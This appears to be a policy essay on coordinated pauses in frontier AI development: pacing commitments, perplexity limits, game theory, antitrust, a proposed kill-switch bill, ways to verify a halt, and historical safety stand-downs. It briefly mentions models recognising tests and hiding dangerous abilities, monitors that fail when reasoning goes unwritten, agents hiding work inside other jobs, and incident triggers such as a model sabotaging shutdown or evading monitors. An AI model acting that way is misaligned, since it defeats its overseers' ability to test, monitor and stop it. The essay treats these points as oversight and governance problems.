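Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published "People must remain in control of the future", signed by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They argue for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and say these limits can change as safety techniques improve. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, the main question should be whether people can still monitor the models. Brockman has explained that reading models' written reasoning may become a less effective way to monitor them as they do more of their computation without writing it down.

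To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gave the actual next tokens the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Engineers can measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to use tools, so a limit could take effect early. But companies would have to test on the same secret text and adjust for differences in how their models split text into tokens. Reinforcement learning can also give a model new abilities without lowering its perplexity. Perplexity doesn't measure persistence either, which was part of the reason OpenAI's long-running model caused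 problems.

OpenAI promised to publish its progress in perplexity, but Tech Trenches notes that it named no threshold, date or enforcement body. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not announce a new delay. It pointed instead to its September pause, which it said had hurt its competitive position.

According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman said that OpenAI had paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint after the Hugging Face breach so that the engineers could work on security. OpenAI has also committed computing power to safety through its new monitoring system.

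### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's delay is hard to verify. Nobody outside the company saw the original date in November, as Tech Trenches points out, and nobody outside will see pretraining begin. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and been about to use the chips for later training stages anyway. That is possible, and the delay would then be a smaller sacrifice than Amodei implies, though it could still be real. Another reader thought an employee would expose a sham, since Amodei had committed himself so publicly.

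Evaluators from METR and other organisations are now embedded at Anthropic and may offer a better check, since they could look at the old schedule and at how the company is using its chips. Neither Anthropic nor the evaluators appear to have announced such a check, and Zvi doubts that the AI companies are giving evaluators all the access they promised.

The delay already appeared in the stock-market prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, which is some evidence that it is real. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic presented the delay as a business risk before the listing and as safety leadership afterwards. But because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even this critic believes that Anthropic delayed something.

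NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the filing gave the purpose as protecting weights and intellectual property from theft, which Anthropic would also want for commercial reasons. Alignment may have been a second purpose from the start, or Anthropic may have added it later. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi concluded from the prospectus that the company would not limit the pace of its work on its own, apart from letting in evaluators, and that its core business plan was recursive self-improvement. If he is right, the 14-day rule is a small departure from what the prospectus led investors to expect.

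Critics also object that Anthropic kept selling new models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, then Haiku 5.5 in October and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Amodei answers that Anthropic has accepted "costly delays" to release and internal use. In October he wrote that holding back Mythos from February to June probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months. The release hold may also have begun after the November models were released, or apply only to more capable ones.

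Investors did not seem worried. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so it is unclear how much the announcement contributed.

A more serious weakness of the 14-day rule is that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. Some safety work also improves capabilities. For example, an agent that finds and repairs faulty RL environments may make the next model both safer and more capable. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases, but Tech Trenches notes that he doesn't say who will check the 14 days or whether anyone will log the jobs that used the new model. Such a log should be easy to keep, and an evaluator could read the doubtful entries. Amodei himself argues for a law because he thinks nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

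That law does not exist yet, even as a bill. A much weaker draft that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress in October would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, whereas Amodei now says that states should generally be free to go further than federal law. Until Congress passes something like his proposal, Anthropic can drop the 14-day rule, as it did its 2023 promise.

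## How rival companies could stop together and prove it

When AI companies stopped some of their work in 2026, each decided alone, usually after an incident of its own. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast transcript from a nonprofit that gives career advice, explains why nobody wants to go first. In any week that a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI allowed for this in 2025 by adding a clause to its safety rules under which it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

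If all the leading companies stopped together, none would lose ground to the others. But each would need a reason to believe the others had stopped.

### When a company would rather stop

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose between pausing capabilities work and continuing it. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. A's payoff comes first, and 0 means business as usual.

| | B stops | B continues |
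|---|---|---|
| A stops | 2, 2 | −3, 4 |
| A continues | 4, −3 | 0, 0 |

Each company gets 2 if both stop, because the danger decreases and neither falls behind the other. If only one stops, it gets −3 and the company that continues gets 4.

A does better by continuing whether B stops (4 instead of 2) or continues (0 instead of −3). The same is true for B, so in this prisoner's dilemma both continue and get 0, although each would get 2 if both stopped.

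If continuing alone is worth 1 instead of 4, the game becomes an assurance game, in which A will stop if it expects B to stop and continue if it expects B to continue. Neither company wants to get ahead by cheating, so they would fail to stop only if they doubted each other.

More generally, let *b* be what a company gains in safety from a joint stop, *c* what stopping costs it, and *g* the value of the ground it would gain by continuing alone. Assume that stopping alone is always a loss. Then:

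- if *g* > *b* − *c* > 0, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma;
- if *b* − *c* > *g*, each will stop if it trusts the other to stop;
- if *b* < *c*, neither company wants even a joint stop.

Companies may disagree about which of these games they are in, because they disagree about how large *b* is. Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow down, so he presumably thinks *b* is small.

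The length of the stop changes *g*. The next table compares B's gain with a lead of 90 days, assuming that A stops completely, B carries on at the current pace, and the length of the tasks that AI models can do doubles every four months.

| Length of the stop | B's gain as a share of a 90-day lead | Extra task length for B's models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1% | 0.6% |
| 14 days | 16% | 8% |
| 180 days | 200% | about 180% |

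A company 90 days behind could end up 90 days ahead by cheating during a 180-day stop. If it cheated during a one-day stop, it would still be 89 days behind, and its customers would probably never notice the gain. The temptation to cheat is far weaker, but a one-day stop also brings much less safety. If *b* shrinks as fast as *g*, the companies are still in a prisoner's dilemma with lower stakes. The value of a one-day stop as a rehearsal might shrink less, which would be the best reason to expect an assurance game instead.

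One advantage of a longer stop is that companies have time to react to cheating. If company A can see within a week that company B has resumed training, A can resume too, and B gains only about seven days, whether the stop was meant to last 14 days or 180. The temptation to cheat depends on how long the cheating would go unnoticed. In a one-day stop, nobody is likely to notice in time to respond.

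If the companies stopped regularly, say on one day each month, they could still respond to cheating the next time. Suppose A values each round at a fraction *δ* of the one before, and B will never stop again if A cheats once. With the payoffs in the first table, A gets 4 by cheating and nothing afterwards, or a total of 2 / (1 − *δ*) by stopping every time. Stopping is at least as good for A if *δ* is at least ½. A single shutdown with no plans for another doesn't give A this incentive to stop.

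Trust becomes harder as more companies take part. If each of seven companies is 95% likely to comply, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all seven comply is about 70%.

### Five steps from a failed test to a restart

The companies could tie a joint stop to a discovery that worries all of them. *Coordinated Pausing*, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett wrote at the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2023, describes how this would work:

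1. Someone tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping people to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to similar ones already in use, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and take the same steps with their own similar models.
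4. The developer isolates the failed model, protects it against theft, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the threshold for stopping.

Alaga and Schuett do not say how badly a model must do to fail, or how similar another company's model must be before that company has to stop too. They want the threshold to be high because a pause is so intrusive, but a high threshold could let a dangerous model through.

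They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has the power to enforce it.

| Version | Who checks | Who decides on the restart | Main objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Whistleblowers and the public | Each developer | Money and prestige can outweigh public pressure, and one company that refuses could do severe harm |
| Agreement between developers | The developers | The developers together | It might break competition law, and a company could breach it and pay the penalty |
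| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Companies may not trust one auditor with so much power, and testing for dangerous behaviour can itself be dangerous |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | Laws take time, companies may lobby to weaken them, and regulators may not enforce them |

Alaga and Schuett think the shared auditor comes closest to being both useful and acceptable to the companies, and they want a legal requirement eventually. In 2023 they knew of only one organisation that could do this auditing, the group now called METR.

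They also worry that a leading company might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold its rivals back, or that a company that was behind might want a pause to catch up. A one-day shutdown on a fixed date would be hard to abuse in these ways, since no company can trigger it and a day isn't long enough to catch up.

A newer problem is that models can recognise tests. 80,000 Hours reports that outside testers found OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe. A model that recognises a test could hide a dangerous ability, and then no pause would start. A pause on a fixed date would still start in this case too, but only because it doesn't depend on evidence.

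Something like the voluntary version happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's public disclosure of the Hugging Face breach led Anthropic to check its own evaluations for the same fault, with no agreement between the two companies. But Anthropic paused only after it found problems of its own, whereas the scheme would have required it to stop similar work as soon as it heard about OpenAI's problems.

### Promises that depend on other people

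A company can also promise in advance to stop if its rivals do. In the payoff table, a reliable promise lets both companies get 2 without either risking −3. Anthropic has said it expects to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably do the same. OpenAI's 2025 clause also makes its conduct depend on its rivals, but it allows OpenAI to match their carelessness.

If two companies each promise to stop only after the other has stopped, neither will stop. Someone has to set a shared date, or collect the promises and announce when enough companies have made them.

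Under a proposal posted online in May 2026, individual researchers would pledge to step away from capabilities work for a set number of months if enough colleagues across the frontier companies made the same pledge. A website would publish the number of pledges at each company, without naming the company. When the total reached the agreed level, signers would take leave, walk out, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety research. Until then, they would give up very little by signing.

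The proposal describes large obstacles. Employers might dismiss people who take part, and many researchers in the United States are on work visas that give them 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their job. Researchers in China could face government pressure. The organisers would also need to confirm where each person works without exposing them to their employer, and nobody has found a way to do this without risk.

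A one-day walkout would be much easier to join, because most people could take a day off. But it would achieve less than a shutdown by the companies, because large training runs mostly continue without the researchers who designed them. As AI does more of the research by itself, a walkout of any length would slow that research less.

The employees who signed the July 2026 letter about pacing AI development disagree about who should build the tools for a joint slowdown. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, would prefer the companies to design them voluntarily before the US government steps in, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed anyway because he would rather have a plan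 than a panicked reaction to a crisis.

### Agreeing on a limit instead of a date

In September 2026 Amodei asked the industry to adopt common safety standards and joint limits on how fast AI may progress without checks, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting. Such limits require a way to measure progress, but Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* podcast that nobody can measure the frontier.

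OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a measure two months later. He had already written in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*. He wanted voluntary slowdowns to become more common until the industry had shared safety requirements, backed by auditors, governments or international organisations.

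On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity. To start the comparison, he published OpenAI's figures, even though they show competitors where the company stands. The figures are logarithms of perplexity on code that OpenAI had kept out of training.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models became much better at hacking and mathematics. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems that the company had been giving its models for over a year. Pachocki expects more such abilities to appear between 0.7 and 0.68. He says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

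He therefore proposes that developers commit to a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. He thinks this is urgent because AI could help produce many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring will speed up enough to keep pace.

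If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the models at 0.99 were about as uncertain as if they were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. The equivalent number is 2.1 for those at 0.76, and would be 2.0 at 0.7. A limit would have to distinguish between very similar numbers, and Pachocki himself notes that companies use different training data and test sets. Microsoft's head of AI says the companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. This is a serious problem for a shared limit but matters less for a company tracking its own progress. Zvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports perplexity as one measure among several, which seems about right.

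The proposal is still an outline. Pachocki named no first limit and no date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that he also did not specify what the milestone would be, how to measure it or who would verify it. Altman backed the idea, but early reports mentioned no other developer that had agreed. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that no comparable measurements from other laboratories are available, so outsiders cannot tell which company would reach a given limit first.

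The order matters because a capability limit affects companies unequally. Suppose A reaches the limit in March, B reaches it in June, and the milestone takes until September. A waits six months and B waits three, and they restart at the same level. The leader loses its whole lead without anyone breaking a rule, so it would agree only if it were quite worried about the danger. But B can't overtake A in pretraining while A waits, because the limit applies to B as well. If all the companies stop on the same date instead, they keep their positions as long as they all comply, but one that cheats can get as far ahead as it likes.

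### Whether competitors may agree to stop

Competition law is partly meant to stop rivals from agreeing to offer customers less. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Alaga and Schuett, who stress that they are not antitrust experts, think that a joint commitment to pause could break either law, and that in Europe companies might break the law just by discussing plans to pause with each other. US courts may also reject safety as a defence if they find that an agreement harms competition.

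They suggest several ways to lower the risk. Each company can make its own commitment without discussing it with the others. An auditor can tell every developer about a failed test, so the developers don't need to contact one another. The companies should avoid sharing commercially sensitive information, agreeing on prices or output in ways that profit them, or punishing a rival that refuses to join. They can also ask the competition authorities for advice before acting.

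For a one-day shutdown, the safest arrangement is probably for an outside organisation to propose the date and for each company to decide separately whether to take part. Each company, though, wants to know what its rivals will do before it commits. It could learn this from their public announcements, but if seven competitors announced the same date within a week, a regulator might reasonably ask whether they had arranged it in private.

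Taking chatbots offline too carries a higher legal risk, because customers pay for that service. Stopping research for 24 hours affects customers only by slightly delaying products. An agreement not to compete in research can still be illegal, but regulators seem unlikely to prioritize a day's delay that many customers would never notice. They would be more likely to act against a six-month pause.

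Governments have granted antitrust exemptions to other industries on matters of public importance, and Alaga and Schuett think a limited one for coordinated pausing may be worth exploring. It could, for instance, require the companies to publish what they agree and discuss only the halt. The exemption would also help with long pauses, and companies could test the procedure on a short one.

The companies already have one place to hold talks that include the government. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that they agreed to establish standards and best practices for safety, and that Altman thinks a discussion of perplexity could further this. But Trump called the accord "morally binding", and an accord without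 legal force can't exempt anyone from antitrust law.

### What governments could order

A government order to stop would remove most of the doubt about competition law, because the companies would be obeying the state rather than agreeing among themselves. In July 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill to create this kind of power. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

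According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, a company would have to be able to stop a model from processing new requests, cut off users, reduce the model's computing power, disable individual abilities and turn the model off completely. The company might also have to move services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version.

The bill covers a system only if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. An unreleased model might therefore fall outside the bill, even though unreleased models caused some of the worst incidents of 2026.

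The secretary of homeland security could issue an order only after certain kinds of incident. These include a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, and unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate, so a company might first have to restrict access or reduce computing power. The company would have to act as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, and confirm that it had complied. Officials could check compliance through audits, operational data, on-site inspections or forensic reviews.

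The government could not use these powers to order a one-day shutdown on a chosen date, because no incident would have triggered them. The duties also apply more to the use of finished models than to training. But a company that had built and tested the required switches would be better prepared for a voluntary halt, and a joint stop would need inspection powers of this kind.

Fines would be up to $2 million a day, rising to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). The higher fine is about a ninth of Anthropic's daily revenue by August, which was roughly $178 million. A company that cared only about money might pay the fine and keep its services running.

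Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that the government is very unlikely to use such a law quickly enough to solve problems like the Hugging Face breach. He also expects companies to do what the law requires and then stop competing on safety. The first objection has some force, since OpenAI disclosed the breach only after it was over. The second is less convincing for a shutdown switch, because companies have little to compete on beyond having one that works.

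The US government seems unlikely to organise a joint stop soon. Trump opposes broad limits on AI development, according to Bloomberg, as cited by the Macedonian outlet Denar in *Главниот истражувач на OpenAI предлага построги контроли врз вештачката интелигенција*. Some legislators are considering a special Senate committee on AI, and the Democrats' large gains in the November midterm elections could lead to more congressional oversight and a conflict with Trump over regulation. A voluntary 24-hour halt might avoid that conflict because it would not need a law.

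### Chinese companies and open models

Western companies fear that developers outside an agreement would use a pause to get ahead, according to Business Today's *OpenAI may hit the brakes on AI development, Sam Altman tells staff*. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought people were exaggerating this danger from China. They expected pauses to be too short for Chinese companies to catch up, and American chip export controls to hold those companies back. They also thought fear of trouble with the Communist Party gave Chinese companies less reason to build frontier models.

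The last argument is weaker now that Chinese companies compete near the frontier. The argument about length still holds for a short stop. If Chinese companies worked through a one-day American halt, they would close about half a percent of their six-to-seven-month gap.

American companies could therefore hold a one-day shutdown without China at little risk to themselves, but it would not show whether an international stop is possible. Including Alibaba and DeepSeek would require an inspector whom both governments trust, or an exchange of records from data centres that both may regard as strategic assets. It could be better to start with something less sensitive, such as having both sides confirm at a set hour that certain announced training runs have stopped.

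Developers who publish their model weights can stop their own training, but they can't withdraw models that people have already downloaded. Alaga and Schuett therefore want companies that join their scheme not to publish the weights of frontier models. During a one-day shutdown, thousands of people could go on modifying open models and using them for research. Few of them have enough chips to train a frontier model, so this would hardly affect who leads in AI. But the organisers could not truthfully claim that all AI development had stopped.

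### Evidence that the work has stopped

A company that joined the one-day shutdown would find it awkward to prove that it had paused AI development, because its data centres would still be handling customers' requests and running safety tests. An inspector would have to confirm that no development jobs were running alongside this work.

Power readings are the easiest evidence to collect from outside. Suppose that 80,000 of the 200,000 chips at the company in the earlier examples normally do work that the shutdown forbids. If these chips stood idle, each would draw about 0.8 kilowatts less, and the grid operator would see the site's demand fall by about 64 megawatts. If the company instead gave them to its safety researchers, demand would hardly change, and its power readings would look much like those of a company that had ignored the shutdown.

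Small violations could go unnoticed. If 4,000 chips kept training, they would draw only about 3 megawatts more than if they were idle, and ordinary changes in customer demand could hide the difference.

Pretraining makes a site's power use rise and fall in a pattern, because its chips work in step. Chips serving separate customers are less synchronised. With fast enough measurements, an inspector might detect a large pretraining run at a site that claims to be doing only inference. But the batteries and power supplies that protect the grid smooth out these swings, so measurements at the site's connection to the grid may not show them, and the inspector would need readings from inside the building.

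The pattern of power use is also much less useful for detecting the other forbidden work. Much of reinforcement learning is inference, because the model has to attempt tasks between updates. AI agents that do capabilities research rely almost entirely on inference to read, write code and plan, so their power use could look just like that of a model serving customers.

Chips, or the software that controls them, could provide better evidence by recording how much the chips compute and how much data they exchange. Training a large model requires constant, heavy traffic among many chips, while a group of chips that serves customers can mostly work by itself. A record of that traffic could help distinguish pretraining from inference even where the power supply is smooth. Each chip could sign its record with a secret key, which would make later changes detectable.

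This works only if the company can't tamper with the chip or leave some of its chips off the list. Equipping existing data centres would take far more effort than a single 24-hour halt is worth, though it could be worthwhile for a pause of months or for regular stops. Even perfect chip records would not show why a model was running, because an agent looking for a safety flaw and an agent designing the next model may use the same model on the same kind of chip.

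Job logs are better evidence of what the work is for. A data centre's scheduling software records which program ran on which chips, when, and for which team. An inspector could compare the jobs logged before and during the halt and ask about any that continued. The inspector can also use the logs to tell training from inference if the company labels its jobs honestly, but could miss renamed jobs, machines the scheduler doesn't control, and work an agent started inside another job.

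The company could publish a hash of the log every hour to make later edits detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The public would learn nothing about the company's research from it, but an inspector who later received the log could check that it was the original. This check would not catch entries that were false when they were first written.

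*Coordinated Pausing* suggests hashing a model's weights to check that the model a company releases is the one that auditors tested. A company could also hash a training run's checkpoint at the beginning and end of a halt. If the hashes matched, that file would be unchanged, but the company could have trained another copy in the meantime.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, could look into such doubts. They can read the scheduler's records, ask engineers why a job is still running and look at what an agent is doing. So of these four kinds of evidence, only their findings can show with any confidence whether work is safety research or capabilities research. They may also learn beforehand that a team plans to move its work elsewhere.

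Inspectors see only what the company lets them see, and a few people can't follow thousands of jobs. They could check a random sample instead. If 5% of the jobs that continued broke the rules, a sample of 60 would include at least one violation about 95% of the time, provided the list of those jobs was complete.

All the companies would also need evaluators on the same day. METR spent 11 weeks on its review of Anthropic alone, and ChinaTalk lists "METR's monopoly on trust" among the problems with the current arrangement. More evaluators would mean more people who might leak secrets or become targets for spies. Alaga and Schuett suggest isolated rooms where auditors can view sensitive material without taking it away.

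Employees are a cheaper source of evidence. A company could let them report violations to a trusted outside party, and many of them would know if a large training run had not stopped. During a one-day pause, though, a few engineers could leave a run going unattended while everyone else believed it was off.

### Work that moves to another day or site

The easiest way for a company to get around a one-day shutdown is to stop for the day and make up the lost training on other days. In a 30-day month, it can do this by running 3.4% more training on each of the other 29 days, if it has spare chips. It could also put off maintenance until the shutdown, or schedule the gap between two training runs for that day. None of this breaks the rules, so even a perfect inspection of the 24 hours would reveal no violation.

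An inspector could instead check the whole month and require total training to be one day's work less than planned. The company would have to submit its plan before the date of the halt was known, because otherwise it could plan extra training to make up for the lost day. Ordinary breakdowns also make the total hard to predict. One day is 1.7% of a 60-day run, and ByteDance lost about 3% of its time to faults even with a very reliable system, so normal variation could hide a secret extra day of training.

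Moving work to another site breaks the rules but is hard to notice. A company may rent chips from several cloud providers, own shares in smaller firms or have data centres abroad. An evaluator in its main office would see none of this without a complete list of sites. Cloud providers could help, since they know which customers are using large groups of connected chips. Alaga and Schuett suggest that these providers could write pauses into their terms of service and restrict access during a pause.

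Hiding work in these ways is much harder for months than for a day. A company can't make up for 180 lost days by running slightly faster in the rest of the year, and a secret site would have to escape attention every day. If inspectors had a 5% chance of discovering a violation on any day, independently of other days, their overall chance would be 5% in a one-day halt, 51% in a 14-day halt and almost 100% in a 180-day halt.

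A 5% chance of being caught may still be enough to deter a company from cheating for a single day, because it would gain so little. Suppose secretly continuing is worth $12 million, the estimated value of 24 hours on 200,000 chips. Cheating then pays on average only if exposure would cost the company less than $12 million / 0.05 = $240 million. The Kill Switch Act's highest fine for one day is only a twelfth of that. But a company caught secretly training during a public safety halt could easily lose $240 million in business, which is less than 0.4% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the August rate.

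## What short safety halts achieved in other fields

A safety stand-down is a short halt of normal work in which people review hazards and procedures. Stand-downs are common in aviation, the armed forces and heavy industry. Many last a single day, which makes them the closest existing parallel to a one-day AI shutdown. Organisations tend to order one after several accidents close together. Accidents often become rarer afterwards, but it is hard to tell whether the stand-down contributed to the decline.

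### The US Air Force's day in 2018

On 2 May 2018 a WC-130 Hercules transport aircraft crashed in Georgia, killing nine people. Six days later the Air Force's chief of staff, General David Goldfein, told every wing that flew or maintained aircraft to hold a one-day safety review by 21 May, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force directs one-day operational safety review* (2018). Accidents with crewed aircraft had become more frequent since the fiscal year began the previous October.

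During the U.S. Air Force's one-day Operational Safety Review, commanders led discussions of training, mission planning, risk management and work on the flight line. They asked their people what might cause the next accident and passed the answers up the chain of command. *Air Force releases findings of Operational Safety Review* lists a high pace of operations, too little time for basic flying skills, too few available aircraft, and a culture of always carrying out the mission. The Air Force then began to return support staff to squadrons and reduce extra duties. One day was enough to collect concerns from a very large organisation, but most of them would take months or years to fix.

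The next year, Class A accidents involving crewed aircraft fell from 30 to 22, and deaths fell from 19 to 2. Class A accidents were then defined as those that killed or permanently disabled someone, destroyed an aircraft or did more than $2 million of damage. Slayton (2022), in *Navy hits pause on flight operations after a string of crashes*, uses a similar fall, on a different count, as evidence that stand-downs work. The Air Force's chief of safety, Major General John Rauch, was more careful. According to Military Times' *Fighter accidents rose in 2019 despite overall decline in mishap rates* (2020), he saw no simple reason for the decline and spoke of numbers returning towards normal, though he didn't think this happened by accident.

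However, F-16 fighters had 90 accidents in the three most serious classes, up from 67 the year before. Crewed aircraft overall had about 47 such accidents per 100,000 flying hours in 2018, 45 in 2019 and 46 in 2020, calculated from the counts and flying hours in Military Times and Air Force Times' *Flight hours plunged during COVID, but aircraft mishap rates ticked up* (2021). Any lasting effect of the review on the overall accident rate was too small to see.

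### Why accidents fall after a bad year

Suppose an air force averages eight serious crashes a year, the crashes are independent, and the underlying risk never changes. By chance, some years will have four crashes and others thirteen. The commander orders a stand-down after any year with at least twelve. If the yearly counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events, this happens about once in nine years, and those years have 13.2 crashes on average. The following years average eight, so the average number of crashes falls by 39% after a stand-down, even if the stand-down has no effect.

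Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It affects any measure taken in response to an unusually bad period, and it could account for much of the improvement in 2019. If the true risk had been the same in both years, a gap as large as the one between 30 and 22 accidents would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. Deaths vary even more because one crash can kill many people. Two crashes accounted for 16 of the 19 deaths in 2018.

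Accidents can also rise after an unusually safe year. Fiscal 2014 was the safest year ever for the Air Force's crewed aircraft. The next year, Class A accidents among crewed aircraft and drones rose from 24 to 35, a total that Air Force Magazine's *Aviation mishaps increase after record safe year* describes as closer to historical norms.

A short run of bad luck can be enough to cause a stand-down. The US Navy ordered one for its aviators after several mishaps in October 2020, within weeks of completing its first fiscal year without an aviation death since it began keeping track in 1922, according to Military Times' *Navy aviation orders one-day stand down following several mishaps* (2020). November would probably have had fewer mishaps even without the stand-down.

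A good test would compare units that stood down with similar units that carried on, but no such study appears to exist, probably because commanders usually stop everyone at once. The closest study, *Carrier Air Wing Mishap Reduction Using a Human Factors Classification System*, looked at a Navy training centre that had a spike in serious accidents in 1998. The centre reviewed its past accidents and adopted a broad plan for managing risk. In combined data from the centre and the fleet, the accident rate was 27% lower in the ten years after the plan than in the ten years before.

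With ten years on each side of the change, one bad year matters less, so regression to the mean is a weaker explanation here. But the study had only this before-and-after comparison, and aviation may have become safer over those two decades for other reasons. The centre had also permanently changed how it worked, which is very different from stopping for a day.

### The Army's halt, and its training without a halt

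In the spring of 2023, two collisions between US Army helicopters killed twelve soldiers within about a month, and an earlier accident had killed two more. The Army grounded its aviators for extra training, and active-duty units had to complete a 24-hour stand-down between 1 and 5 May. *Fort Novosel conducts safety stand-down* (Morris, 2023) describes sessions on accident statistics, mission approval, risk management, flying several aircraft together and maintenance training. Investigations were still under way and the Army had seen no pattern among the accidents, so it had no particular fault to correct.

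Army Times' *Op tempo, training complexity pose risk to aircrews, per aviation boss* (2023) reports that the Army's top aviator said later that year that the stand-down mostly confirmed problems people already suspected, such as overworked units. Then the accident rate went up. The U.S. Army Combat Readiness Center's *FY24 Aviation Annual Assessment* (2025) gives 0.50 Class A flight accidents per 100,000 hours in fiscal 2022 (a record low), about twice that in 2023, and 1.90 in 2024 (the worst rate since 2007). In April 2024 the rate for the year so far was 3.22, according to Defense News' *US Army faces uphill battle to fix aviation mishap crisis* (2024).

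That month the Army tried a different approach, which it called a "stand-up", giving aviators extra training while operations continued. In the U.S. Army's *Media Roundtable on Aviation safety stand-up*, a general explained that this was "far more empowering" and that some ongoing operations were critical. Trainers now also had a specific lesson to teach. Analysts had studied five accidents in which an AH-64E Apache helicopter suddenly swung to the right at high power and low speed, and in every case the crew had failed to push the left pedal all the way. For the rest of the fiscal year, the Army's accident rate was 0.86, close to its five-year average.

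Specific training without a halt may work better than a halt with a general agenda, but the stand-up is weak evidence for that. A rate of 0.86 over the remaining months means only about three accidents, and the stand-up began when the rate was so high that it would probably have fallen anyway. The 2023 stand-down is more informative. It followed a run of fatal accidents, so chance alone should have brought the rate down, yet the rate rose. It might have risen further without the stand-down. The U.S. Army Combat Readiness Center also found that the average active-duty aviator had about 300 fewer hours of flight experience in 2023 than in 2013, and a day on the ground does not restore those hours.

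### Boeing's quality day

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, came off an Alaska Airlines 737 Max 9 in flight. Inspectors then found loose bolts on other Max 9s, according to FLYING's *Boeing to Shut Down Facility for a Day*. On 25 January Boeing stopped 737 production and deliveries for a day to focus on quality and safety. Stand-downs are common in heavy manufacturing, but AviationSource News reports that Boeing had never before paused production for a whole day for this purpose.

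Boeing's quality stand-down at its Renton factory lasted 15 hours over two shifts and involved about 10,000 employees, with a third shift to follow the next week, according to KING 5's *Boeing holds 'quality stand down' at Renton factory* (2024). Managers went over the recent problems, and teams inspected work and looked for improvements. AviationPros' *Boeing To Hold Quality Stand Downs at All Commercial Sites* reports that some employees suggested ways to make the work instructions clearer. Boeing doesn't seem to have published a cost. At seven and a half hours each, the employees spent about 75,000 working hours on the stand-down. Any cost from delayed aircraft would be additional.

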